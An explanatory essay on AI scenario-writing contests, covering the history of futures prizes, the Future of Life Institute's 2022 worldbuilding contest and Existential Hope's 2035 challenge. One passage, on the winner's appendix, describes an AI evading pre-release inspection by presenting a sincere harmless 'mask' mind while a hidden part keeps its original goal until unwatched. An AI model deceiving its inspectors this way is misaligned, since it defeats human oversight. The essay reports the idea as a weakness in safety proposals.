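# Scenario-writing competitions about the future with AI, and what makes a 2035 scenario hopeful and realistic

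## What a scenario contest is and how it differs from a forecasting tournament

In a scenario contest, people describe a possible future and a panel of judges awards prizes to the best descriptions. Several organisations have run such contests about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022, and the scenarios in the most recent ones are set in 2035 or 2040. The organisers essentially ask entrants to describe a world with powerful AI that a sceptic would find believable and an ordinary reader would like to live in.

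The hard part of writing a 2035 scenario is making it both believable and attractive, and showing how the world gets there from here. It is fairly easy to describe a believable 2035 that looks like today with faster computers, or an attractive one without poverty or disease.

Organisers write a brief, which sets out the assumptions entrants must accept and the parts they must submit, and a rubric, which lists the criteria, sometimes weighted, that judges use to score entries. Briefs about AI often assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Organisers' definitions vary. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova defined AGI much more strictly, as AI "at least as good as a human in every task".

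### One claim about AI tutors, written four ways

Professional futurists still disagree about what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) call it essential to their field but concede that much about scenario planning remains in dispute. Here, a scenario means a description of one possible future and the events that lead to it, and its writer does not claim that this future is the most likely one. A forecast is a probability that someone gives to a defined event by a defined date, so that others can score it later. A vision describes a future that its writer wants, and it may leave out how to get there. Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and coherent imagined world, as novelists and film studios do for their stories. Contest entrants use it to explore a possible future of the real world.

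A forecaster asked whether AI tutors will be common in schools in 2035 might write (all details invented): "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2035 at least half of English secondary pupils will use an AI tutor every week, according to the education ministry's yearly survey." In January 2036, somebody can look up the survey and check how close the forecast was.

A vision of the same thing might read, "Every child has a patient tutor who knows her well, and no child falls behind for lack of money." Nobody can score that as a forecast, and it includes nothing about who pays for the tutors.

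The scenario writer has to supply the missing events. For example, in 2028 two counties short of maths teachers license an AI tutor for homework. Results rise in one county and stay flat in the other. An inquiry finds that teachers in the successful county had kept control of the homework the tutor set. In 2031 Parliament makes that arrangement a condition of funding. By 2035 most pupils have both an AI tutor and a teacher who reads the tutor's notes.

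From there, a worldbuilder works out the surrounding details, such as who owns the record of every mistake a child has made since she was six, whether exams survive, and what teachers' unions bargain over. Aguirre, who presented the 2022 contest with Yelizarova, said that a writer who puts a character in a self-driving car must likewise decide who owns the car and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking. He thinks the Future of Life Institute's format raises questions that people miss when they think about the future in the abstract.

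In practice the forms mix. The article *The world in 2050*, subtitled "a normative scenario", began as something close to a vision. Participants in the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, identified and rated norms for 2050, and the article then used the views of 550 people to describe how the world met those norms. Working back from a desired end to the steps that would produce it is called backcasting, and many contest entrants also do this without using the word.

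A scenario can be useful even when everyone knows that events will not follow it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote five scenarios with ten endings for *The future of AI*. It chose them for diversity as well as plausibility, and describes their numbers as "directional insights rather than precise predictions". GO-Science, the British government's science office, left policy responses out of the five narratives in *AI Scenarios 2030* because officials use the narratives to test policies. Governments will respond to AI somehow, so these narratives would be wrong as forecasts.

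### Plausible and probable

A future is plausible if it could happen by steps that a reader can follow from today. This is a much weaker claim than saying it is probable, which means it has a high chance of happening. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence for a reader to consider it "occurrable".

The two standards differ more than they seem to. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the steps before it. A sceptical reader who checks them one at a time will accept every step, but the chance of the whole chain is about 11% (0.8^10).

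Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it easier to believe. "AI tutors are common in 2035" covers every way that could happen. "AI tutors are common in 2035 because Parliament tied funding to teacher control in 2031" covers only one, so it is less probable, but the reason makes it easier to believe. A contest therefore has to choose whether to reward probability or plausibility. Forecasting tournaments reward probability. If a scenario contest did the same, entrants would do best to leave out events, names and dates, and the winner would be a cautious paragraph. Scenario contests reward plausibility instead, which encourages detail but gives up the chance to check the winner against a survey in 2036.

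Scenario planners in business and government split over the same choice long ago. Crawford, a researcher at the University of Strathclyde, describes a common division of the field into approaches based on plausibility, preference and probability. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), a conceptual paper that calls its findings tentative, suggests that some of these "infertile distinctions" could be dissolved.

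A scenario forecast is a hybrid in which the writer tells a story with dates and tries to get it right. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* points to Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 scenario that anticipated chatbots and several other developments, and to a successor that his team designed "to be as predictively accurate as possible". The hybrid is closer to a forecast than other scenarios are, but a writer can pick the most likely branch at every step and still end up with a chain of events that has an 11% chance of happening. Readers can fairly score the separate claims, which means treating the scenario as a set of forecasts.

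### Three kinds of prize

Prizes for thinking about the future with AI fall into three groups, according to what the money rewards.

In contests for imagined worlds and stories, a panel chooses the winners. The panelists judge the entries by a rubric, or sometimes by little more than their own taste, and decide within weeks or months. Most of the contests since 2022 work this way, including the Future of Life Institute's contest for worlds in 2045 and the later Existential Hope challenge for worlds in 2035.

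Argument prizes reward persuasion. The organiser states a view, such as a probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and pays for the essays that do most to change it. These prizes can also be awarded without waiting to see what happens, but the result depends heavily on whom the entrants have to persuade and what that person already believed.

Forecasting tournaments reward forecasts that match what happens. Organisers usually use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score when she states the probability she actually believes. The best-known rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a prediction about AI tutors has a 60% chance of coming true. If she writes 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36,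 or 0.24. If she writes 90% to sound bold, her expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33.

A panel contest has no such mechanism. An entrant may privately give her hopeful 2035 a 2% chance and lose no points, because the judges don't ask how likely it is. This isn't cheating, since she promised only a plausible future, and an unlikely one may still be plausible. But readers can't tell from a winning scenario how likely its writer thinks it is.

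Scored forecasts have gaps too. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story *The World in 2050* (2000), speculators trade "idea futures", contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and policymakers treat the prices as the best available probabilities. A character asks who would bet on the end of civilisation, since the winner could never collect. Long horizons create a milder form of this problem. A forecaster who cares about prize money has little reason to work hard on a question that won't pay out until 2035, whereas a scenario contest can award a prize this year for a story about 2035.

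### Paid scenario writing before 2022

Companies paid for scenarios decades before anyone paid for scenarios about AI in particular. In the mid-1980s Honeywell, an American electronics firm, ran a yearly Futurist Awards Competition for college students. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cabot Senior Wins in Essay Contest*, each entrant to the third round wrote two essays predicting technology in 2009 and one on its social effects, and ten first-place winners received $2,000 and a summer internship. Terms were used more loosely then, and "forecasting" could mean what is now called scenario writing. In *Honeywell's Competition Creating Opportunities For Students*, a newspaper article of the time, the futurist Earl Joseph said that nobody can predict and that people can only forecast, by which he meant telling others what could happen.

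Another round of the Honeywell contest had a single $10,000 award and about 450 contestants. Hedy Oliver, a part-time technical writer, won it with a set of imagined letters from 2010, in which secretaries have become obsolete and people run machines by voice. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Essay on Future Nets $10,000 for Student Now* that the judges were scientists and engineers who looked for creativity, clarity and feasibility. Some later contests dropped the feasibility criterion.

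In 1988 EDS, an IT company, and the Sunday Times offered British students £2,010 for an account of information technology in 2010. About 250 people entered, and Mick West won with a mock computer magazine from that year, which included adverts and a recall notice for a robot doctor. He also predicted that every child would have a computer and that AI would do some of the teaching. In *The IT2010 Competition*, West (2007) reviewed his entry line by line and found the AI teacher "not really there yet" but still on track for 2010, which turned out to be wrong. His entry did describe home shopping, online banking and encrypted messages fairly well, three years before the World Wide Web became available to the public.

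The Economist and the oil company Shell ran a much larger contest in 2000, on the theme of the world in 2050. Entrants could write up to 3,000 words on any social, political, economic, technological or environmental issue of the mid-century, according to the part of the brief reproduced in Burch (2000), *Bill Douglass wins Economist "The World in 2050" Essay Contest*. More than 3,000 people from 75 countries entered. Eight essays shared $65,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for first place. William Douglass won with a letter from a Bangladeshi boy to a friend in the United States, set in a world of obsolete oil rigs and fixed-term marriages. The judges admired the writing and the mix of things that might change with things that might endure, according to the press release posted in Douglass (2001), *My essay from The Economist / Shell writing competition now available online*. The release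 does not mention whether they thought any of it was likely.

Bostrom entered his dialogue about idea futures in the same competition, according to a message of his quoted in the mailing-list reply *Re: The World in 2050* (Tymes, 2000). When he put the dialogue on his website, he warned readers not to put too much weight on its timeline, because the contest had fixed the year. The same caution applies to any scenario whose date the organiser chose.

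The Shell prize continued under new themes and attracted some mockery. When the 2003 question was "Do we need nature?", Kingsnorth (2003) published a satirical entry, *Do we Need Nature*, in the New Statesman, thanking the sponsors for daring to ask it.

### Paying for hope

Judging by the criteria that survive, none of these early prizes required the future to be a good one. That requirement came later, along with a complaint that visions of the future were too gloomy. In 2014 the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports research in physics and cosmology, held an essay contest on how humanity should steer its future. The brief, circulated in Sandberg (2014), *Essay contest*, opens by observing that dystopian visions are common in film and literature and optimistic ones rarer, and it warns against "potentially self-fulfilling prophecies of gloom and doom". One of its suggested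 questions was what the best state is that humanity can realistically achieve. Aguirre co-edited the book of winning essays, Aguirre, Foster and Merali (2016), *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, and six years later he presented the Future of Life Institute's contest with much the same complaint, now about AI.

Two arguments support the complaint. Yelizarova argued that people who have seen only bleak futures have little to work towards. Aguirre argued that a society that imagines only disasters may avoid some of them but will not know what to build. He also conceded that we will not end up living in any of the worlds that entrants design.

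A prize for hopeful scenarios could reward wishful thinking. One of Honeywell's own winners had used his social essay to warn against "technological utopianism". A fairly clear test case is "Seat 14C", a 2017 contest by XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs technology competitions, and the Japanese airline ANA. Entrants wrote a short story about a passenger whose flight lands in 2037. The press release in The Qwillery's *New XPRIZE Anthology* (2017) lists three criteria, none of which is plausibility: a unique vision of the future, adherence to the prompt, and alignment with a techno-optimistic view. The winner, Aidan Menuge, beat more than 1,400 entries, according to Locus' *Menuge Wins XPRIZE Short Fiction Contest* (2017), and received a package worth $10,000, mostly a trip to Tokyo on ANA. GeekWire remarked on the clever product placement, and the campaign later won a public-relations award,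 according to Ragan's *XPRIZE attracts A-list science fiction authors to contribute to awareness campaign*.

Under those criteria, a writer who doubted the optimistic view could only lose points by showing that doubt, so the optimism of the winning stories reflects the rubric and is not evidence about 2037. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any contest whose brief rules out bad futures. Yelizarova saw the danger and said she wanted people to feel more positive "not in a naive way". Whether a contest achieves that depends on what else it requires entrants to show.

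FQxI's rubric gives some reason to think this is possible. Relevance counted for a third of the score and interest for two thirds. Interest included being "technically correct and rigorously argued", and the rubric gave no points for optimism as such. According to FQxI's list of winners, the judges gave a special commendation to an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, which he introduced on his blog under the title *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*.

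## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest for worlds in 2045

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, opened its contest on 1 January 2022. It asked teams to design a world in 2045 that contains AGI and that people would want to live in. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, the worlds had to be believable and internally consistent. Entrants did not have to pick the most probable future.

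The institute wanted policy ideas as well as cheerful stories, and a similar exercise in 2019 had given it some reason to expect them. The 40 or 50 people it gathered that year imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer has to a client. Aguirre said on the institute's podcast that the idea had since led to two published papers.

### Seven ground rules

Entrants had to accept seven assumptions, which the institute listed in its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*.

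| Ground rule | What the entrant no longer has to settle |
|---|---|
| The year is 2045 | How far ahead to look |
| AGI has existed for at least five years | Whether AGI arrives, and whether people survive its first years |
| Technology is advancing rapidly and AI is transforming the world sector by sector | Roughly how fast change comes |
| The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power | Who wins a race to build AGI |
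| India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players | Whether AI leaves these regions behind |
| There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes | Whether the world gets through at all |
| The world is not dystopian and the future looks bright | Whether the result is good |

The last two rules matter most, because they let someone who expects AGI to kill everybody enter, and win, without arguing that it won't. The rules leave open how people avoided the catastrophe, as the institute explained in a note added to the post on 21 January. The first question on the entry form asked how the world had kept AGI safe. Aguirre admitted some tension between AI that can do almost any human job and a world that still looks much like ours, but he thought explaining it was part of the entrant's task.

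Some readers of the launch post thought nobody could explain the slow progress after AGI that the rules required. One expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI, so he thought no story that followed the rules could be plausible. An organiser replied that the institute wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and that it had tried to vary one thing at a time. He added that Metaculus, a forecasting site, then gave about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. By the organiser's own figure, slow progress was possible but unlikely, even before anyone added peace and a balance of power.

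Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written *What 2026 looks like* the year before, raised a different worry in the comments. Whether AGI goes well depends partly on things nobody controls, such as how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment). He thought writers who needed a happy ending would make convenient assumptions about all of these. He compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have written about a milder virus and better masks, and a government that planned around those stories would have planned badly. He advised the institute to tell entrants to keep the background realistic and reach the good outcome through actions, however difficult, instead of playing on "easy mode". An organiser agreed that worlds saved by people's choices are more useful than worlds saved by luck, and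 said the institute would consider changing the rules.

### What entrants had to submit

An entry had four parts, starting with a timeline from 2022 to 2045. Each year needed at least two events and one data point, such as a rise in GDP, so a full timeline had at least 46 events and 23 data points. The institute marked entries down if they covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified them if they covered fewer than ten. This format tests whether the writer has any path from the present to 2045, since gaps are hard to hide when every year needs events, and it gives readers dated claims to check later. It is a weaker test of whether the events cause one another, because an entrant could list 46 inventions and treaties without explaining how any of them led to the next.

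Entrants had to write two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following a person through one day in 2045. The stories show whether the large changes in an entry's world reach ordinary life. Writing "wealth is shared equally" in a timeline is much easier than showing how someone then spends the day.

Entrants also answered 14 questions, mostly in under 250 words each. Several were about how AI stayed safe, whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, and how countries avoided an AI arms race. Others were about the distribution of wealth, the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and how people find fulfilment. The two about human rights, one on the United States and one on a country of the entrant's choice, are probably the most useful to a sceptical reader, because they were the only questions that required entrants to name a loss. Entrants had to say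 which rights people enjoyed less in 2045 than in 2022, as well as which they enjoyed more.

The last part was a picture, a video, a piece of music or another work without text. It tested whether a world could appeal to people who would never read a timeline. It was not popular with writers. One reader of the launch post planned to feed prompts to an AI image generator until something decent came out. The winner ran out of time and drew a single picture.

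### Entries, money and judges

About 500 people or teams registered and 144 finished, according to The Millennium Project, whose own team was among the fourth-place winners. The 144 teams had 352 members from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists.

Sources disagree about the prize money. The Future of Life Institute advertised $100,000, but *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum article, gave the figure as "up to $140,000". The prizes listed in the institute's launch post total $60,000, with $20,000 for first place, $10,000 for each of two second places, $2,000 for each of five third places, and $1,000 for each of ten fourth places. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of $2,000 each, for a maximum of $70,000.

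The institute wanted people to work together, so it increased the prize for larger teams and doubled it for a team of five. If every winner had been a team of five, the total would have been $140,000, which is probably where IEEE Spectrum's figure comes from. The $100,000 figure looks like a round estimate, since nobody could know the total before the winning teams were chosen. The first-place winner worked alone, so his prize stayed at $20,000.

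The launch post says that a world had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules, and that the four parts should fit together. It does not weight these criteria, so entrants could not tell how much plausibility they might give up for a more attractive world. Neither the launch post nor the newsletter that announced the results (Jones, 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*) names the judges.

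The public could influence how the finalists ranked, but not which entries became finalists. After the judges picked the finalists, the institute put them online for a month so that anyone could vote and comment. The judges saw this feedback before they ranked the finalists.

### "To Light"

The winners disagreed even about how many AGIs there should be. One second-place world has a single AGI that helps to run nearly everything, and a third-place world keeps its only AGI in quarantine. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* describes a finalist team from Nairobi that imagined more than 1,000 AGIs, raised like human infants. Guillaume Riesen later interviewed the makers of eight winning worlds for the Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023).

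Mako Yass, who lives in Auckland and studied logic and computation, won first place with "To Light". He told Riesen in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on life extension that he entered mainly because others called the brief impossible and he saw flaws in their argument.

Yass assumes that as developers train more powerful systems, one of them will suddenly start making its own plans, and that nobody will get a second try if its goals are wrong. He proposes inspecting systems before release. Researchers would learn to read what a system expects to happen in the world, and then question it. If its answer implied that humans would be extinct within 50 years of its release, world leaders who had heard only abstract arguments would now have evidence. Their fear would lead to a global alliance that builds a safe AGI in highly secured virtual spaces.

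The alliance governs advanced AI at first, and every institution researching it must join. Later an AGI called Peace works to reconcile what different people want. Everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, though Yass doesn't claim to know exactly how that would work. Drones shaped like doves hand out Brightmoss, an AI-designed pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Some people move their minds into sturdier forms and settle in structures around the sun.

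The remaining problem is that some people refuse all this. They live in low-tech communities, where a false rumour spreads that Brightmoss comes from a flesh-eating fungus, and they still age and die. Nobody forces them to take the pill, and Yass regards each death as a tragedy.

Riesen called this world one of the most complete transformations among the entries. It is very different from the one in the ground rules, where the US, the EU and China still balance one another and AI spreads through the economy one sector at a time. The judges seem to have read these cautious rules fairly loosely, or to have liked the rest of the entry enough to accept the difference.

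### "Core Central"

Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, created "Core Central", which shared second place. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, fellow finalist Jackson Wagner recommended it to anyone who wanted a history of AI as it might appear in a UN report.

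CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises a world called "Meraki". A supercomputer beneath Antarctica hosts Core Central, which directs continental and regional Cores, which in turn handle much of the administration below them. Most people rarely notice the Cores and instead deal with Avatars, friendlier and often embodied systems that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. John Burden, one of the team, took the idea partly from the octopus, which has much of its brain in its arms.

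Two things keep the system safe. One is a UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, whose human and Avatar officers check that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures. An AI system founded this agency, so a sceptic might question how far to trust its oversight. The other, which CSER calls more important, is a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. CSER's summary doesn't describe what the researchers discovered, so it leaves largely unexplained how the funding solved the hardest problem in the scenario.

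National governments survive but rely more and more on the Cores. The EU federalises further, and South America and Africa form similar unions. Governments that adopt the system do well, and others join because they see that it is useful. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on a more centralised world, Burden explained that the timeline stops as countries are about to vote on merging into a single polity. Stopping there keeps the scenario within the ground rules, which Aguirre had said excluded a world government.

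The team was fairly open about the drawbacks, including that dictators and historically powerful countries lose standing. Burden accepted that so much centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, and hoped that people and AI would keep each other in check. When Riesen asked whether a regional Core would be loyal to its own region, Burden wasn't sure how to answer. He said the system might take steps that are unpopular at first to nudge society towards unity.

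Seven authors with different views also produced a messier world than one author would have. Burden's teammate Henry Shevlin thought the lack of a single clean story made it more realistic. The world has robot butlers and standoffs over autonomous weapons, and people still argue about justice.

### "Hall of Mirrors"

The third-place world "Hall of Mirrors" is much darker. Michael Vassar made it with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. Vassar is a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

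The scenario's only AGI, Siren, belongs to DeepMind and is almost completely isolated. It composes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen subjects. DeepMind screens everyone who hears the music and monitors them afterwards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on narrow AI, Vassar said that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would mean letting the world end almost immediately. Progress elsewhere is slow because computing is expensive, funding has dried up for political reasons, and most people can't tell AGI from the enhanced chatbots they already have.

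Those chatbots change everything else. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap, and medicine and therapy are much better. But in the United States only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything on a large scale, and elected officials influence their supporters instead of passing laws. Inequality persists. People live in separate media bubbles, and perhaps hundreds of millions of them are in pornographic worlds where AI effectively controls their minds. Office workers spend their days on office politics and see AI therapists to recover.

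Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that the institute was not "trying to push utopia" and only wanted futures that were not dystopian. "Hall of Mirrors" is a borderline case. Its defenders could say that most people in its world live calmly and comfortably, and that it includes drawbacks that other entries leave out. But that world is unstable by design, since Vassar said that quarantine can't last and that a permanent solution will be needed sooner or later. A ground rule required the future to look bright in 2045, and it is debatable whether this one does.

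Vassar didn't think his scenario was likely either. His best guess was that AGI would take longer than the contest allowed and that humanity would survive for that reason. In his story, AGI arrives early, as the brief required, and people handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He called that combination "extremely contrived."

### The doubts that entrants kept out of their entries

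Yass posted a long appendix to "To Light" on 1 June 2022, while the public was still commenting and before the judges announced their ranking. In a reply to Wagner's guide, he told readers that it examined his proposals "in brighter and harsher light".

The most serious doubt concerns the inspections on which Yass's whole imagined world depends. A system that expects inspection could build a harmless mind as a mask. This mind would take up most of the machinery and sincerely believe what it told the inspectors, while a much smaller hidden part kept the original goal and waited until nobody was watching. Yass did not know how to prevent this. He had thought of the problem while writing the entry but put it aside to meet the deadline, hoping that an AGI might sometimes fail to think of the trick. By the time he wrote the appendix, he doubted this too.

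His entry at first implied that inspection could show that a system was safe, and the institute let him correct this. In the appendix he makes the weaker claim that inspection only has to work some of the time, because a reassuring answer proves little but one alarming answer could be enough to make governments act. This argument is reasonable, but it still requires a dangerous system to reveal that it is dangerous before any system has learned to hide it.

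In the entry, a convention works out how to combine the preferences of all humanity after a week of relaxed discussion. The appendix lists this among the jokes. Yass didn't expect it to happen, but he worried that forecasting endless conflict might help bring that conflict about. He left out other risks because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in something written for the general public.

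The contest's deadline, word limits and requirement that entries be hopeful gave him some of his motives for hiding weak points, but he also had others. None of the 14 questions was about where the entry was most likely to fail, so entrants lost nothing by leaving that out.

Wagner and Vassar also had doubts about their entries. Wagner's showed governments making wiser decisions with the help of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. In a comment under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, he admitted that his story made the adoption of these markets look effortless and inevitable, when he really thought it "a bit of a longshot". Vassar expressed doubts in an interview after the prizes were awarded. A person who read only the three entries could easily miss how unsure their makers were.

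Yass published his doubts before the final ranking and still won. This is only one case, and the judges may never have read the appendix, but it suggests that an organiser could ask every entrant for a page of doubts without deterring the good ones.

### Later contests about danger

The institute's 2022 launch post argued that too vivid a picture of the risks can make people react to the possibility of disaster, however improbable, and turn against a technology altogether. The institute hoped the winning worlds would give it something positive to present alongside its warnings.

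Two years later, the Future of Life Institute ran *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for the best creative educational material on superintelligence and its dangers. Entries were open from 31 May to 31 August. The contest rules gave entrants a reading list on how superintelligence might harm humanity and how to reduce the danger, rather than the 2022 contest's ground rules about a peaceful 2045. Nine judges chose from more than 180 submissions, and six works shared $70,000, including a grand prize of $20,000 (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

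Another contest, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, gave entrants less freedom over their message. It offered more than $100,000 for digital media based on the main ideas of a single essay warning about the risks of AI. The organisers wanted entries to bring those ideas to more people and move them to act, so someone who disagreed with the essay would have had little reason to enter.

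## The Existential Hope challenge for worlds in 2035

The Future of Life Institute kept paying for hopeful futures after its own contests had turned to danger. In July 2026 it published details of a $485,000 grant to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has supported work in fields such as nanotechnology since 1986. On the grant page, *Foresight Institute* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gives the purpose as expanding a programme called Existential Hope. The name stands for the belief that humanity can flourish and not merely survive, according to Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*

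The programme goes back to 2018, when Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, looked online for material on good futures with AI and found almost nothing. She started collecting such material herself, according to Existential Hope's *A day in your life in 2035?*, which introduces the programme's short film. The programme has also published scenarios and run contests, including one in 2026 for worlds set in 2035.

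The grant may not have paid for the contest's prizes, because the grant page appeared after the contest closed and doesn't mention it. But the two organisations were already connected. In *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the Future of Life Institute lists Foresight's worldbuilding course, dated February 2025, among its sub-projects, next to the institute's 2022 contest. Aguirre gives one of the course's guest lectures. Similarities between entries to the two contests are therefore weaker evidence of what people in general hope for than they would be if the organisers were unrelated.

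### A free course and $10,000

The Existential Hope newsletter announced the AI Futures Challenge 2026 on 12 May, with a deadline of 30 June. Entrants first had to take a free online course of about an hour and a half. To describe a world in which AI had gone right, they then answered open-ended questions on a form and uploaded pictures or other media.

The challenge offered $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, the best transformative technology, the most inspiring vision, the best transformed sector and the best institution. In the announcement, *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026), Existential Hope said the money was for young people, who needed no prior knowledge. But the rules let anyone aged 16 or over enter, alone or in a team, according to a June copy of the challenge page, *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*.

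The rules also allowed AI tools. A chatbot can write a fluent description of 2035 in a minute, so judges can infer very little from good prose about how hard an entrant has thought. They can infer more from the entrant's choices, such as who pays for something or who loses by it, although a chatbot can suggest those too.

The Existential Hope team judged the entries itself. It had also made the course, so it knew exactly what it had asked for, but it may have found it easier to like a world that followed the course than one that contradicted it.

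The Foresight Institute wrote in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Worldbuilding Hopeful AI Futures*, that its course was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already worried about AI. It recommended the course for outreach and teaching. On another forum, elteerkers, in *elteerkers's Quick takes*, also invited more experienced thinkers to contribute worlds, hoping this would make the worlds more diverse and plausible. Without many such contributors, the entries mostly reflect what beginners imagine after 90 minutes of instruction.

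In late June, nine days before the deadline, the World Gallery, where Existential Hope displays submitted worlds, had ten pages, with eight worlds on the first. If no other page had more than eight, the gallery held at most 80 worlds. Some may not be contest entries, since anyone who takes the course can submit a world, and one on the first page has "NOT REAL SUBMISSION" in its title. More entries could also have arrived before the deadline.

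Existential Hope planned to announce the winners in mid-July 2026. Searches in early October found no list of winners, though the programme may have published one. By September, Existential Hope was advertising its next $10,000 prize, for memes and other short media about a realistic, hopeful future.

### What a judge would have to check

The challenge page has four criteria, without weights: imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness.

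Imagination means that the world contains something new and stretches what feels possible. A judge can't assess this from a single entry, because she has to know which ideas are already common. For example, three of the eight worlds on the gallery's first page open with some form of decentralisation, which might look new to a judge who had read only one of them. In "The Open Horizon Network" the world has abandoned "profit-driven digital monopolies", in "The Dawn of the Living Council" corporate networks have failed, and in "The Golden Future World" clean energy is decentralised.

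Ambition grounded in reality requires a world that is big but close enough to today that "you could trace a path there". To trace that path, the judge needs to know who acts first, what money and legal powers they have, and how long similar changes took in the past. Suppose an entry has a new kind of medicine in every clinic by 2035. That leaves about nine years for laboratory work, trials, approval and manufacturing, and a single drug has often taken longer. If the entrant replies that AI speeds up the laboratory work, the judge should look for whatever speeds up the trials.

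This criterion combines the size of a change with how well the scenario supports the path to it, and the two often conflict. A scenario with an enormous change and a weakly supported path could get the same score as one with a modest change and a well-supported path, and entrants could not know which the judges would prefer.

Coherence means that technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together. The simplest check is to follow one change through the rest of the entry. For example, a basic income of $12,000 a year for 50 million adults costs $600 billion a year. If AI has replaced most office workers in the same world, the government has lost much of the income tax they used to pay and has to fund the basic income some other way.

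To count as hopeful, a future must be "meaningfully good without feeling naive". Judges have to ask who it is good for, since average incomes can rise while the poorest people lose their jobs. Naivety is harder to check because it depends on the reader. An economist and a sixteen-year-old could disagree about whether an entry about free healthcare was naive without either being wrong.

### The worksheet

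The course has five modules, and students finish each one by filling in part of Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*. It begins with a description of 2035 that students must accept. In this scenario, AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction, and it speeds up progress in healthcare, energy, materials science and space. Automation has badly disrupted knowledge work (roughly, office and professional jobs). Support such as universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has not kept up. Many people have fallen behind, and access to AI's benefits is unequal and unjust.

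This starting point is less comfortable than the bright future that the Future of Life Institute's ground rules required in 2022, and about halfway to the realistic background that Kokotajlo had asked for. Entrants have to deal with unemployment and inequality, but the challenge assumes that humans still control AI, so entrants never have to explain how people kept that control.

The frame is also slightly confusing because it and the entrant's vision both describe 2035. An entrant who has solved unequal access by then has arguably contradicted the frame, but leaving it unsolved makes her world less hopeful. The most sensible reading is probably that these problems arise before 2035 and that people in her world have made some progress towards solving them.

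In the first module, students name one thing that gives them hope, explain why it matters and turn it into a one-sentence vision. In the second, they choose a technology and describe how it changes life in 2035, who drives its development and what unintended consequences follow. They also choose between Tool AI, which stays under human direction, and "Replacement AI", although the challenge's framing already treats AI as a tool. The difference matters less for jobs than one might expect from the names, because if one lawyer with a good AI tool can do the work of five, the other four may lose their jobs even though a human directs everything the AI does.

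In the third module, students list three to five values and then describe one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of them. Describing a mechanism can reveal conflicts between values that are hard to see in a list, and these conflicts are worth writing about. For example, a law could promote fairness by requiring every public clinic to offer AI diagnosis to all patients, and protect privacy by letting any patient delete their records from the system. But if enough patients delete their records, the AI may get worse for everyone else.

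### Working backwards from 2035

The fourth module uses backcasting. The writer starts with the future she wants and asks what must be true shortly before it, then what must be true before that, until she reaches a step someone could start today. This is a good way to find missing steps, but a complete set of steps isn't evidence that anyone will take them.

On the worksheet, students sum up their vision and then write what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. Students who fill in these lines from top to bottom are telling the story forwards. It would be better to start with 2033, since that answer determines what 2030 has to contain.

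Students give only two dates before 2035, whereas the Future of Life Institute had required at least 46 events. That many events is a lot of work for a beginner, but a timeline with only two intermediate steps can leave out much of what happens between now and 2030. Some of the other questions make up for this by having students name an obstacle or ethical tension, describe other paths their world could have taken, and suggest one action that someone could take immediately.

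They also say which part of the plan might be too idealistic and how to make it more realistic. In the fifth module, they critique their own work again, saying what might be too easy and what could get in the way. The 2022 contest had no such question.

The fifth module is a summary of the finished world, and the smaller prizes match some of its lines closely.

| Part of the final summary | Matching $1,000 prize |
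|---|---|
| Vision statement | Most inspiring vision |
| Two technologies | Best transformative technology |
| New or reformed institution | Best institution |
| Transformed sector | Best transformed sector |
| Image or video (optional) | Best visuals |
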